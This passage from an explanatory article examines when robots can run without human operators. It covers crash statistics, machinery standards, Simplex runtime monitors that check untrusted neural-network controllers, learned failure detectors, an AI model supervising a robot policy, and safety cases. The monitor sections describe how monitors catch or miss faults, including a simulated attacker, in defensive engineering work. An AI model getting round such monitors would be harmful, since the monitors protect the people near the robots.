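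| Waymo's fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Shown to be below 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

*The rule 3/N covers only the top row. The others use the equivalent Poisson bounds.*

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a difference in deaths. The human figure also includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. About a fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's 64 crashes did. People probably have fewer fatal crashes per mile on slower streets, which would make their record there harder for Waymo to beat.

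Waymo's record shows that a car without an operator can injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets, but it doesn't settle whether such a car also causes fewer deaths. No fleet has driven nearly enough miles to show whether an operator would prevent deaths. Even if driverless cars had fatal crashes as often as human drivers do, detecting a 30% effect would take about 3.4 billion miles with operators and as many without.

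## Safeguards that do the operator's job

To prevent an accident, an operator has to see the problem, judge it dangerous and stop the robot. When nobody is watching, the robot's design and equipment have to do all three. Factory engineers faced this challenge long before robots drove on public roads, because a press can crush a hand faster than anyone could reach a switch.

### Design first, warnings last

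The basic international standard on machinery safety, ISO 12100, gives designers three steps for reducing a risk, in order of priority:

1. Design the hazard out, or make it smaller. A robot arm with weak motors can't break a bone, however badly its software fails.
2. Guard against what remains. A fence keeps people away from a strong arm, and a switch on the gate cuts the arm's power when someone opens it.
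3. Tell people about the remaining risk through warnings, instructions and training.

An older edition of the standard, ISO (2003), explains that the steps come in this order because safety that comes from the machine's own characteristics is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and people may bypass them or ignore instructions. A draft revision from ISO keeps the three-step method.

The restaurant in Cupertino could have applied all three steps to its dancing robot. A lighter robot with a gentler dance would have done less damage. A distance sensor could have blocked the dance whenever a table was within reach. Relying on staff to keep the robot away from tables is the weakest measure, and it failed when a guest made a request. Continuous watching has a similar weakness because it also depends on a person following instructions.

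An emergency-stop button supplements these measures. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. It is still worth fitting, because a passer-by may need to free a trapped person or stop the robot in a situation that its designers did not expect.

The European Union's machinery regulation requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning sound or light. This doesn't help with silent failures, which the machine can't detect.

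The ISO (2010) standard does not cover risks to property, domestic animals or the environment, so a manufacturer could follow it fully and still sell a robot that ruins carpets or destroys itself.

### A simple program that checks a complex one

A fence works without any judgment, but a robot that moves among people needs something to judge constantly whether it is getting into trouble. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the robot while it works and can warn, restrict or stop it. But a program able to check every decision of a complicated robot might have to be just as complicated, and just as likely to contain mistakes.

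Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed a way around this called the Simplex design. He explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Suppose engineers have a fast program that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or change any item. Then they check that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

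A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether turning left is the right decision. Simplex therefore checks whether the robot could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would put the robot in.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the robot to safety from that state.
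4. If so, the robot carries out the command, even if it looks odd.
5. If not, the backup takes over. The complex controller can resume once the robot is well away from danger.

Bad commands can still get through, but only if the robot can recover from them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the 747 rules can handle.

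Sha counts human operators among the components that engineers can't verify. One of his examples is a hospital pump that gives more morphine when the patient presses a button, and has to be safe whatever the patient does. A Simplex monitor could similarly check a remote driver's commands, which would reduce μ, the harm that operators add. Such a monitor might have stopped the Tesla in Dallas before the remote driver steered it into a parked SUV.

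Researchers have tested the design on real and simulated machines. In *SOTER* (2018), it kept a drone safe despite untrusted controllers and deliberately inserted bugs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, found that it also kept mobile robots safe despite injected faults. The main drawback, they point out, is that the monitor can allow only states from which engineers have shown that the backup can recover. If engineers can show this for only some of the recoverable states, the backup will interrupt the robot when nothing is wrong.

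Engineers don't always have to prove the backup correct in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes the same approach, in which the machine can return at any time to the last safe path it computed.

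### A stopping-distance rule

For a wheeled robot that can stop anywhere, the backup controller is just the brake. The robot's state is recoverable if it can stop before hitting anything. Suppose a laser scanner measures distances ten times a second and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second squared. The monitor allows a speed of *v* metres per second only if the nearest obstacle is at least

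0.3*v* + *v*²/4 + 0.1

metres away. The 0.3 seconds covers a scan that is already 0.1 seconds old, 0.1 seconds until the next check and 0.1 seconds for the brakes to take hold. The middle term is the braking distance, and the last term allows for 10 cm of measurement error. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the robot, the monitor has to add the distance they could cover before it stops.

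| Speed | Distance needed, still obstacle | Distance needed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 1.19 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.93 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.70 m | 3.78 m |
| 3 m/s | 3.25 m | 6.13 m |

*Invented example.*

Suppose the robot's neural network drives it toward a wall at 2 metres per second. When the scanner measures 1.75 metres to the wall, the monitor lets the robot continue. At the next check the distance is 1.55 metres, so the monitor overrides the network and brakes, and the robot stops about 15 cm from the wall. The monitor can do this without any information about why the network was driving the robot toward it.

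The monitor responds much faster than a person. The robot would travel 4.5 metres before starting to brake during a person's takeover time of 2.25 seconds, compared with 0.6 metres during the monitor's 0.3 seconds. The monitor also checks as thoroughly in the eighth hour as in the first minute.

A monitor can't help when someone appears inside the stopping distance, as the girl in Santa Monica did. It could treat the edge of the sensors' view as a possible obstacle, which would slow the robot at blind corners. But a car that did this beside every parked vehicle would travel very slowly.

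In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version for a small rover. A neural network drove the rover along a 20-metre corridor while a monitor checked lidar distances ahead and to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. If the rover got closer still, the monitor stopped it, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

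The researchers drove the rover at an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and in another run threw a cardboard box in front of it. It stopped in time both times. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, and the monitor kept the rover slow enough to finish the course safely. These are demonstrations in one corridor, so they don't give a failure rate. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front one because larger side zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

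### When stopping isn't safe

A minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state) is easy for a warehouse cart to reach, but harder for other robots. If the cart's brakes clamp shut whenever they lose power, it will stop even if its computer fails, and the worst result is usually a blocked aisle.

| Robot | If it simply stops | A safer way to finish | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart | It blocks an aisle | Brake and stay there | Brakes |
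| Drone with rotors | It falls | Land somewhere clear | Motors, battery, navigation |
| Balancing humanoid | It topples over | Squat or sit, then cut the power | Leg motors, balance sensors |
| Car on a railway crossing | It waits in the path of a train | Drive clear, then stop | Motor, steering, a view ahead |

The car's monitor has to act before the car reaches the tracks, because braking is no longer a safe backup once the car is on them. The monitor should let the car enter the crossing only if there is room to stop on the far side.

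A drone's monitor has to act while the battery still holds enough energy to reach a landing site and land. Suppose a drone uses 300 watts, flies at 10 metres per second and is 2 kilometres from the nearest site. Getting there takes 200 seconds and about 17 watt-hours, and a 30-second landing takes another 2.5. The drone must head for the site before its battery falls to about 19 watt-hours plus a reserve for wind. If the monitor waits until the battery is nearly empty, it will detect the problem correctly but too late for any safe action.

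A humanoid's backup controller must be able to keep the robot balanced. Nesti and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem, a pole balanced on a rotating arm. When a push made the neural network lose control, the monitor switched to a simple controller, which steadied the pole before the network resumed. The slowest exchange between the two parts of the system took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle. A walking robot has many more joints and can trip, so its backup is much harder to keep simple. That is a problem for Simplex, which depends on engineers being able to trust the backup.

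Some backups that don't stop the machine are still simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a ground-collision avoidance system that uses a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

What a robot is holding can matter as well. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A rule against hot objects near children could make it freeze with the pan in its hand. They suggest it should slow down, keep a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 cm, and put the pan down farther off, stopping only if it can't keep that distance.

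A safety manoeuvre can also do harm when the robot has misjudged its situation, as when the Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over. The monitor therefore has to choose which backup to use as well as when to switch to it.

### Programs that predict failure

Learned failure detectors are trained on past successes and failures to recognise problems that rules about distance, speed and battery charge can't detect. Examples include an arm that has picked up the wrong tool and a wire that is about to get stuck.

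Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, tested one such safeguard on a robot that steers a thin guidewire and a catheter through veins in the head. Doctors can use this route to place electrodes in the brain's blood vessels without opening the skull. The controller learned to steer entirely in simulation. The researchers then tested it on two stretches of the route, in the vein model it had trained on and in a new one.

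Their detector is a separate neural network. It uses the guidewire's positions, how they are changing, and how far the run has progressed to estimate the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps, or just under three seconds. It gives a warning when that chance reaches 50%.

| Simulated veins | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Training model, lower stretch | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 (2.3%) |
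| Training model, upper stretch | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 (0.8%) |
| New model, lower stretch | 144 of 145 (99.3%) | 7 of 105 (6.7%) |
| New model, upper stretch | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 (0.9%) |

*Results from Robertshaw and colleagues.*

The typical warning came about three seconds before failure. That is enough time for a program to react, but it leaves little time for a person who has to work out what is wrong.

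The results were much worse on the physical test bed, where the robot steered through 3D-printed veins under X-ray and succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs, often passing the 50% warning threshold. On the lower stretch, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part of successful runs. On the upper stretch, it reached about 40% to 60%.

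Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the wire's movement, its timing or the tracking of its position differed between the simulator and the test bed. Timing could explain a lot, because successful simulated runs used about a fifth of the time allowed on average, while successful physical runs used between about 30% and 60%. If the detector had learned that long runs usually fail, it would raise false alarms about slow but successful physical runs. This is a guess, but *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that detectors can benefit from such a shortcut. In its simulated tests, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that counted only elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly.

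The vein robot could also pull the guidewire back automatically for ten steps if the estimated risk stayed above 80% for six. Robertshaw and colleagues didn't compare this with leaving the wire alone, and they warn that pulling back could prolong the procedure or rub the wire against the vein. They want a person to keep supervising for now.

### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined what happens after an alarm. They ran two robot policies on simulated handling tasks, saved the robot's state at regular points, and replayed the runs from those points to see what would have happened if the robot had continued or tried a recovery. This gave them 128,340 alternative endings to 1,562 runs. They used a formula to calculate the penalty for stopping and starting again, instead of replaying it.

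When a robot stops and starts again, a correct alarm saves the rest of a doomed attempt, and a false one wastes a good attempt. The two balance when the share of successful runs with a false alarm equals

failures per success × saving per failure ÷ cost per false alarm

For one of the policies, there were about 0.159 failures for every success. The researchers measured costs in resets, and assumed that a typical successful run takes time worth a tenth of a reset. Stopping a failure at the very start would then save 0.23 resets. A false alarm would cost about 1.24, mostly for the reset itself and partly for the new attempt. Even a perfect detector could therefore afford false alarms in only about

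0.159 × 0.23 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 2.9%

of successful runs. The researchers' estimates for the two policies ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of this policy's failures. But on average it did so 60% of the way through the time limit, which cut the affordable rate to 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it.

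These failures only wasted time, and harmful ones would justify many more false alarms. If one run in 1,000 caused damage equivalent to 100 resets, a detector that always prevented it would be worth using even with false alarms in up to roughly 8% of successful runs. A monitor's value, like a human operator's, also depends on how often the robot fails. When the researchers weakened one policy until it failed in about a third of its runs, acting on a detector's alarms sometimes did reduce overall losses.

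An alarm can be more useful if the robot responds to it better. Among 66 failures of one policy, only 14 included a point from which the robot was likely to succeed by simply continuing. A short scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go of what it was holding if necessary and backed away, raised the number to 34. Neither response was likely to work at any point in the other 32, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have rescued at most about half of these attempts, unless the robot started again or had a better way to recover.

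### An AI model as the supervisor

A general AI model that can interpret pictures could judge what has gone wrong and suggest a remedy, which is closer to what a human operator does. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, built such a supervisor, called RoboHarness-Zero, and tested it on simulated kitchen tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi:

1. The policy receives the whole instruction and controls the robot.
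2. After about eight seconds of movement, Astra looks through the robot's three cameras and judges whether the current stage of the task has progressed.
3. If it has, Astra leaves the policy alone.
4. If the robot has stalled or chosen the wrong object, Astra rewords the instruction. The policy still controls the robot.
5. If the robot physically fails twice at the same stage, Astra can take over for a limited time by writing short programs that move it. A dropped object or an unsafe movement can justify taking over sooner.
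6. Astra returns control to the policy and checks whether the robot is progressing.

In one run, the robot had to choose a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board, but it picked up a knife. Astra told it to fetch the green-handled peeler, but it still delivered the knife. Astra then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the robot's policy completed the task.

The policy completed 115 of 200 tasks alone and 141 with Astra. To see how much of the improvement came from supervision, Shen and colleagues also had a program repeat the original instruction every eight seconds without judging anything.

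| | Policy alone | Instruction repeated | Supervised by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 115 tasks the policy had solved alone | 115 | 96 | 104 |
| Of the 85 tasks it had failed alone | 0 | 17 | 37 |
| **Total solved** | 115 | 113 | 141 |

*Results from Shen and colleagues.*

Astra rescued 37 of the 85 failures and lost 11 tasks that the policy had solved alone. Neither number is purely the effect of supervision. A program that only repeated the instruction also solved 15 of the 37, so the policy might have managed some of them on a second try. The program also failed all 11 lost tasks, so the policy may have been lucky the first time. But Astra had intervened in all 11. In three, it missed the object it was trying to grasp, and a flaw in the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so it couldn't try again.

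Astra's main weakness was in correcting failures. It intervened in 46 of the 48 tasks that the robot failed both with and without supervision, so in the chain's terms, these supervised runs mostly failed at *c*, the correct response.

Astra was also slow. An average run needed 71 requests to the model, and waiting for answers took up 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but objects around a real robot keep moving. A supervisor that checks every eight seconds can notice that a robot is stirring a pot before adding all the broccoli, but it is too slow to take over emergency braking.

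### Rescues against new failures

A supervisor raises the number of completed tasks only if it rescues more failures than it spoils successes. If a robot succeeds alone with probability *b*, and the supervisor rescues a fraction *q* of its failures, the largest fraction of successes that the supervisor can afford to spoil is

*q*(1 − *b*)/*b*

This is the same trade as in the operator formula, where prevented failures have to outweigh the harm that the operator adds.

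| Robot's success rate alone | Affordable losses at Astra's rescue rate (44%) | Affordable losses at an 80% rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 32% of successes | 59% of successes |
| 95% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

*Calculated from the rule in Shen and colleagues. The 80% rate is invented.*

Astra lost 9.6% of the policy's successes, which mattered little because the robot failed so often. At the same rates, it would lower the success rate of a 95% reliable robot to 88%. The drop might be smaller in practice, because Astra would intervene less often with a better robot. With four other policies, Astra lost only one of 59 successes.

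The same rule applies to a human operator. If a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, an operator who rescues 80% of its failures will still lower its success rate by spoiling more than about one success in 1,250. Nobody has tested human supervisors on these kitchen tasks, so we don't know whether they would do better than Astra. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, only help from more experienced people clearly improved the robot's performance. A person might well be better than Astra at recovering a dropped object, but would struggle to watch a reliable robot for hours. Astra's longest run contained only 3.6 minutes of movement, so we don't know how it would perform over a whole shift.

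Counting tasks also gives every loss the same weight. Preventing a fire is worth spoiling a sandwich, so a supervisor concerned with safety should step in more often than the table indicates. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that reducing interventions can save money but make the robot less safe if it doesn't get help it needs.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor can fail at the same moment as the robot it checks. Suppose a robot misses one obstacle in 1,000 and its monitor misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one obstacle in 100,000. But if a fifth of the robot's misses have a cause that makes the monitor miss too, such as fog or a gap in shared training data, both will miss about one in 4,800. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the robot's other misses would reduce this only to about one in 5,000.

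Kim and colleagues want monitors that share as little as possible with the robot's own software, including training data. But they acknowledge that this is hard to ensure with large AI models, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same material. This possible overlap is a serious objection to using one AI model to check another.

Copies of the same learned software can share design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends the usual remedy of different sensors and simpler methods. A rubber bumper that cuts the motors on contact doesn't depend on recognising what it has touched. The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off had its own radar and would probably have prevented the Tempe crash.

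A monitor that runs in separate software can still fail along with the controller if both rely on the same sensor. Nesti and colleagues isolated their rover's monitor from its neural network so that an attack on one couldn't reach the other. But both used the same three lidar distances, and the camera was used only to detect a code marking the end of the course. Neither the monitor nor the network would have detected a glass door that the lidar missed.

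Simple rules also miss dangers that depend on meaning. Kim and colleagues point out that a program enforcing physical limits can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. They therefore propose one check on the robot's plans, which can use an AI model, and another on its movements, which enforces physical limits regardless of the first check's result. A stopping-distance rule would not have kept the Waymo car in Austin from passing the school bus, because nothing was in its way. Waymo did have a person independently checking the meaning of the scene, but that person gave the wrong answer.

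## When a robot may run without an operator

Whether a robot can run without an operator depends on what it does, where it works and how good its software is.

Most driverless systems keep someone who can order a stop. Metro controllers can halt trains, and California requires remote assistants to be able to immobilise a robotaxi. Strictly, such a robot isn't operator-free. But a person who acts only after an alarm or a phone call will be too late in most emergencies, so the robot has to be acceptably safe even if that person does nothing. That requires six things:

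1. The robot has set limits and recognises when it is about to leave them. To test this, take it to each limit unannounced and see whether it turns back or stops.
2. Its dangerous failures are rare enough for the damage they can do. To test this, set a maximum rate for each type of harm and gather enough evidence to show that the robot stays below it.
3. It detects those failures without a person. To test this, cover a camera, break a wire or load a wrong map, and count the faults it misses.
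4. It can reach a minimal risk condition from anywhere it is allowed to go. To test this, shut down its main software at the worst possible moment.
5. It stays safe when it loses its connection. To test this, cut the link to one robot and then to the whole fleet.
6. The company can find failures afterwards and halt the fleet. To test this, measure the time from the first incident until the last robot with the same fault is off the road.

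### Robots that fell short

Engineers call the conditions a robot is designed for, such as places, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. Writing these limits down is much easier than recognising them on the road. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of trouble with construction zones, and resumed them later that year. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

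Nobody was hurt, but on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

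How rare a failure must be depends on the harm it causes. Cruise estimated that the defect behind its 2023 crash could cause a dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a crash with a serious injury or death about every 4.8 million miles. If every collision from the defect caused a serious injury, this one defect would account for 5% to 48% of the serious crashes allowed under a limit set at the human rate. If the limit were one tenth of the human rate, a collision every 10 million miles would be almost five times the limit.

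In June 2019, a broken wire on a driverless train in Yokohama kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system registered the change anyway. The train set off backwards and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. Covering that distance takes about seven seconds at normal metro acceleration, so a driver would probably have had time to stop the train, as would a simple automatic check that the wheels were turning the right way.

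In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. A harmless rounding error had caused a diagnostic program to register a mismatch in the car's location data, and the driving software shut down. Nothing steered or braked after that, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A safety driver might not have prevented the crash, since people in urgent situations need an average of 2.25 seconds to take over.

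The Predator B off San Diego failed the lost-connection test when it began climbing while its battery was running out. A whole fleet can also lose its human help at once. During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly, though some cars may have stopped more than once. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

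Cruise failed the last test because its driverless cars stayed on California's roads for about three weeks after its leaders learned of the dragging. Halting a fleet also takes care, because stopping every car where it is would look like what happened in the blackout. California's new emergency orders instead give companies two minutes to direct their cars out of an area.

### How safe is safe enough

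One possible standard is that a robot should do at least as well as a human doing the same job. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving asked for roughly this, a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving. The standard is easy to explain, and it avoids keeping dangerous human drivers on the road while waiting for a perfect machine. But a good average can hide a serious danger to some people. A fleet could cause 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be ten times worse than them around school buses, as Koopman estimated Waymo was.

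Another standard is that the robot alone should be at least as safe as the same robot with an operator. French rail regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. A robot meets this standard if the operator prevents no more harm than they add, so the result depends heavily on how good the operator is.

The third possibility is an absolute limit, which applies however safe a human or a supervised robot would be. The table compares all three, using a rate of four injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and an absolute limit of one. The attentive operator prevents 30% of the robot's crashes, the inattentive one prevents 1%, and each adds 0.1 crashes per million miles.

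| Robot and operator | Crashes alone | Crashes with operator | As safe as a human? | As safe as with the operator? | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor robot, inattentive operator | 6 | 6.04 | No | Yes | No |
| Fair robot, attentive operator | 3 | 2.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Good robot, attentive operator | 0.8 | 0.66 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very good robot, attentive operator | 0.2 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

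*Invented crash rates, per million miles.*

The comparison with an operator gives an absurd result for the poor robot, which passes only because its operator is nearly useless. It also sets a strict standard for the good robot. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, supervising it for a million miles costs $2 million and prevents 0.14 injury crashes, or about $14 million per crash prevented. Most injury crashes are minor, so the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Supervising the fair robot costs $2.5 million per crash prevented, and that robot isn't safe enough to run alone anyway.

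The most defensible rule sets an absolute limit and requires the robot to match a competent human in each important situation, such as passing a school bus. The comparison with an operator then helps decide whether keeping one is worth the cost.

Household robots need an absolute limit on risk because there is often no useful human record to compare them with. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose a million homes, each with 2.5 people, have a robot that works two hours a day. That limit would allow 2.5 deaths a year, or one every 292 million hours of operation. Showing by testing alone that the robots meet the limit would take about 880 million hours without a death, more than a year of running all million robots. The maker must therefore rely mainly on design, for example by using motors too weak to cause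 a serious injury.

### Driverless metros

The driverless metro is the clearest accepted case of a robot without an operator on board. Kobe's Port Liner opened in 1981 and Lille's metro in 1983. By 2018, there were 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, according to the International Association of Public Transport (UITP).

Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep other traffic off the track, so these trains don't have to interpret a street. They also cannot swerve. The platform is the hardest remaining place, and a driver is less useful there than one might expect. A train entering a station at 50 km/h needs about 95 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the emergency brake slows it at 1.3 metres per second squared. The driver can therefore do very little for someone who falls 30 metres ahead.

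Platform doors keep people off the track. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides in South Korea* (Chung, Kang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the doors reduced suicides at Seoul's stations by 89%. Some driverless lines, including Vancouver's older ones, instead use sensors that stop trains when something enters the track at a station.

The signalling system sends each train permission to travel a certain distance, and a computer on the train keeps checking that the train can stop within that distance. If the permission doesn't arrive, the train brakes. A robot cart uses the same stopping-distance rule, but the train gets the distance from the signalling system, so it doesn't have to recognise what is ahead.

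Engineers design the most critical rail safety functions to fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. For a line that runs 100 trains for 20 hours a day, that means less than one such failure of a given function every 137 years. Engineers can't confirm this rate with test runs, so they rely on duplicated computers and mathematical proof. They used formal proof on the safety software for Paris's Line 14, which opened in 1998. Proof is feasible because the software checks narrow conditions, such as whether the doors are closed.

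Controllers still watch the whole line and talk to passengers, and roving staff still drive broken-down trains by hand and evacuate people. A stopped train is not always safe. When breakdowns stranded trains in Vancouver in July 2014, passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track.

The record is good but not spotless.

| Line | What happened | Would a driver on board have helped? |
|---|---|---|
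| Osaka, 1993 | A train failed to brake at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people | Probably, with a separate brake |
| Yokohama, 2019 | A train set off backwards and hit the buffers | Probably |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | A person driving an empty train by hand hit an automatic train head-on, and more than 200 people were hurt | A driver caused it |
| Shanghai, 2022 | A passenger died after platform doors trapped her | Possibly |

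Automatic trains with an operator on board have also had fatal accidents. In Washington, DC, in June 2009, the track equipment failed to detect a stopped train, and the automatic controls drove another train into it. The operator of the moving train hit the emergency brake too late. She and eight passengers died.

None of this evidence measures exactly how much a driver contributes to safety. When Paris automated Line 1, it also added platform doors, so comparing accidents before and after would attribute some of the doors' effect to the software. Still, four decades of service are strong evidence that trains can run safely without drivers on lines built or rebuilt for driverless operation.

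### Why streets and homes are harder

A driverless car in a city has to share the road with people. It must recognise a child, a closed lane and a police officer's gesture, and it has no equivalent of a track circuit, which uses a current in the rails to detect trains, for checking whether the way is clear. The places where it can stop safely change from street to street. A metro operator can copy the signalling from one line to another and expect the same rules to apply. Waymo, by contrast, had trouble on freeways despite its good record on city streets.

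A robotaxi does have one advantage, because people already drive on the same streets and their crash records provide a standard that it can realistically beat.

A robot vacuum cleaner has far less information about its surroundings than either, and has no control centre. But Newton's Roomba was light and slow, so it could safely run while the family slept, with some risk to the carpet. A humanoid that carries hot pans can do more harm. It works among children and pets, its owner rearranges the furniture without telling the manufacturer, and it can't simply cut the power when something goes wrong. Leaving it unsupervised with a toddler therefore requires a much stronger safety argument.

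### Making the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 and drafted mainly by Koopman, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The developer chooses the claims and has to defend them, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

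An argument for removing a safety driver might run like this:

- The main claim is that the car is acceptably safe with nobody on board, on named streets and at up to 45 mph.
- To support it, the company argues that the car doesn't need the driver to prevent crashes. Its evidence includes replays of every time a driver stepped in, and track tests of situations too dangerous to stage in traffic.
- It also argues that something else now does the driver's other jobs, such as noticing smoke, checking that a door is shut and talking to the police.
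- Finally, it argues that it will find out quickly if any of this stops being true.

The replays leave out any danger the drivers missed, so the case also needs tests that don't depend on a driver's attention, such as planted faults and a second review of the recordings.

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check the claims after launch. For example, if a company claims that its cars stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, one car driving past counts against the claim even if no child is nearby. By that measure, the violations after Waymo's update were a reason to restrict its cars near buses until evidence supported the claim.

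A safety case can also go wrong because the people who write it usually want a particular conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and that careful work would have revealed the hazard. A reviewer of a robotaxi's safety case should therefore look for evidence that the cars still need drivers.

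California now requires a safety case covering at least 14 areas for a robotaxi permit, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to evaluate it, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Companies objected that the requirement goes further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. To allow commercial service, the DMV has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define the term, so companies must argue that their cars are safe without knowing what level of safety is enough.

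### Taking the driver out in stages

Uber gave up developing its own self-driving cars after the Tempe crash, but it is now returning to the business with partners, as Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, describes. The company Nuro supplies the driving software and Lucid builds the car, an electric SUV called the Gravity. They removed the driver gradually:

1. From December 2025, Nuro tested the cars day and night in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston with a safety driver. It also ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, which included pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way, according to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*.
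2. From April 2026, Uber employees could book rides with a safety driver on board. That spring Nuro also received a permit for driverless tests in two counties at up to 45 mph, as Electrek reported.
3. On November 24, the partners announced driverless tests on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.
4. Employees will take the first driverless rides. The public launch, originally planned for 2026, should follow in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

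Nuro waited about half a year after receiving the permit, and all four cities are in one of the two counties the permit covers. Starting small limits how many people a mistake can hurt. It also reveals problems that a safety driver unknowingly hides, such as a passenger who leaves a door open.

A small trial can't prove much about crashes, though. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to launch a service with ordinary cars. Taking Waymo's figure of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the chance of at least one injury crash in 50,000 driverless miles is:

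| Car's injury crash rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 17% |
| Twice as high | 31% |
| Ten times as high | 85% |

The driverless phase would probably reveal a very dangerous car, but a car twice as dangerous as a human driver would complete it without an injury crash more than two thirds of the time. The rest of the evidence that the car is safe has to come from the safety case.

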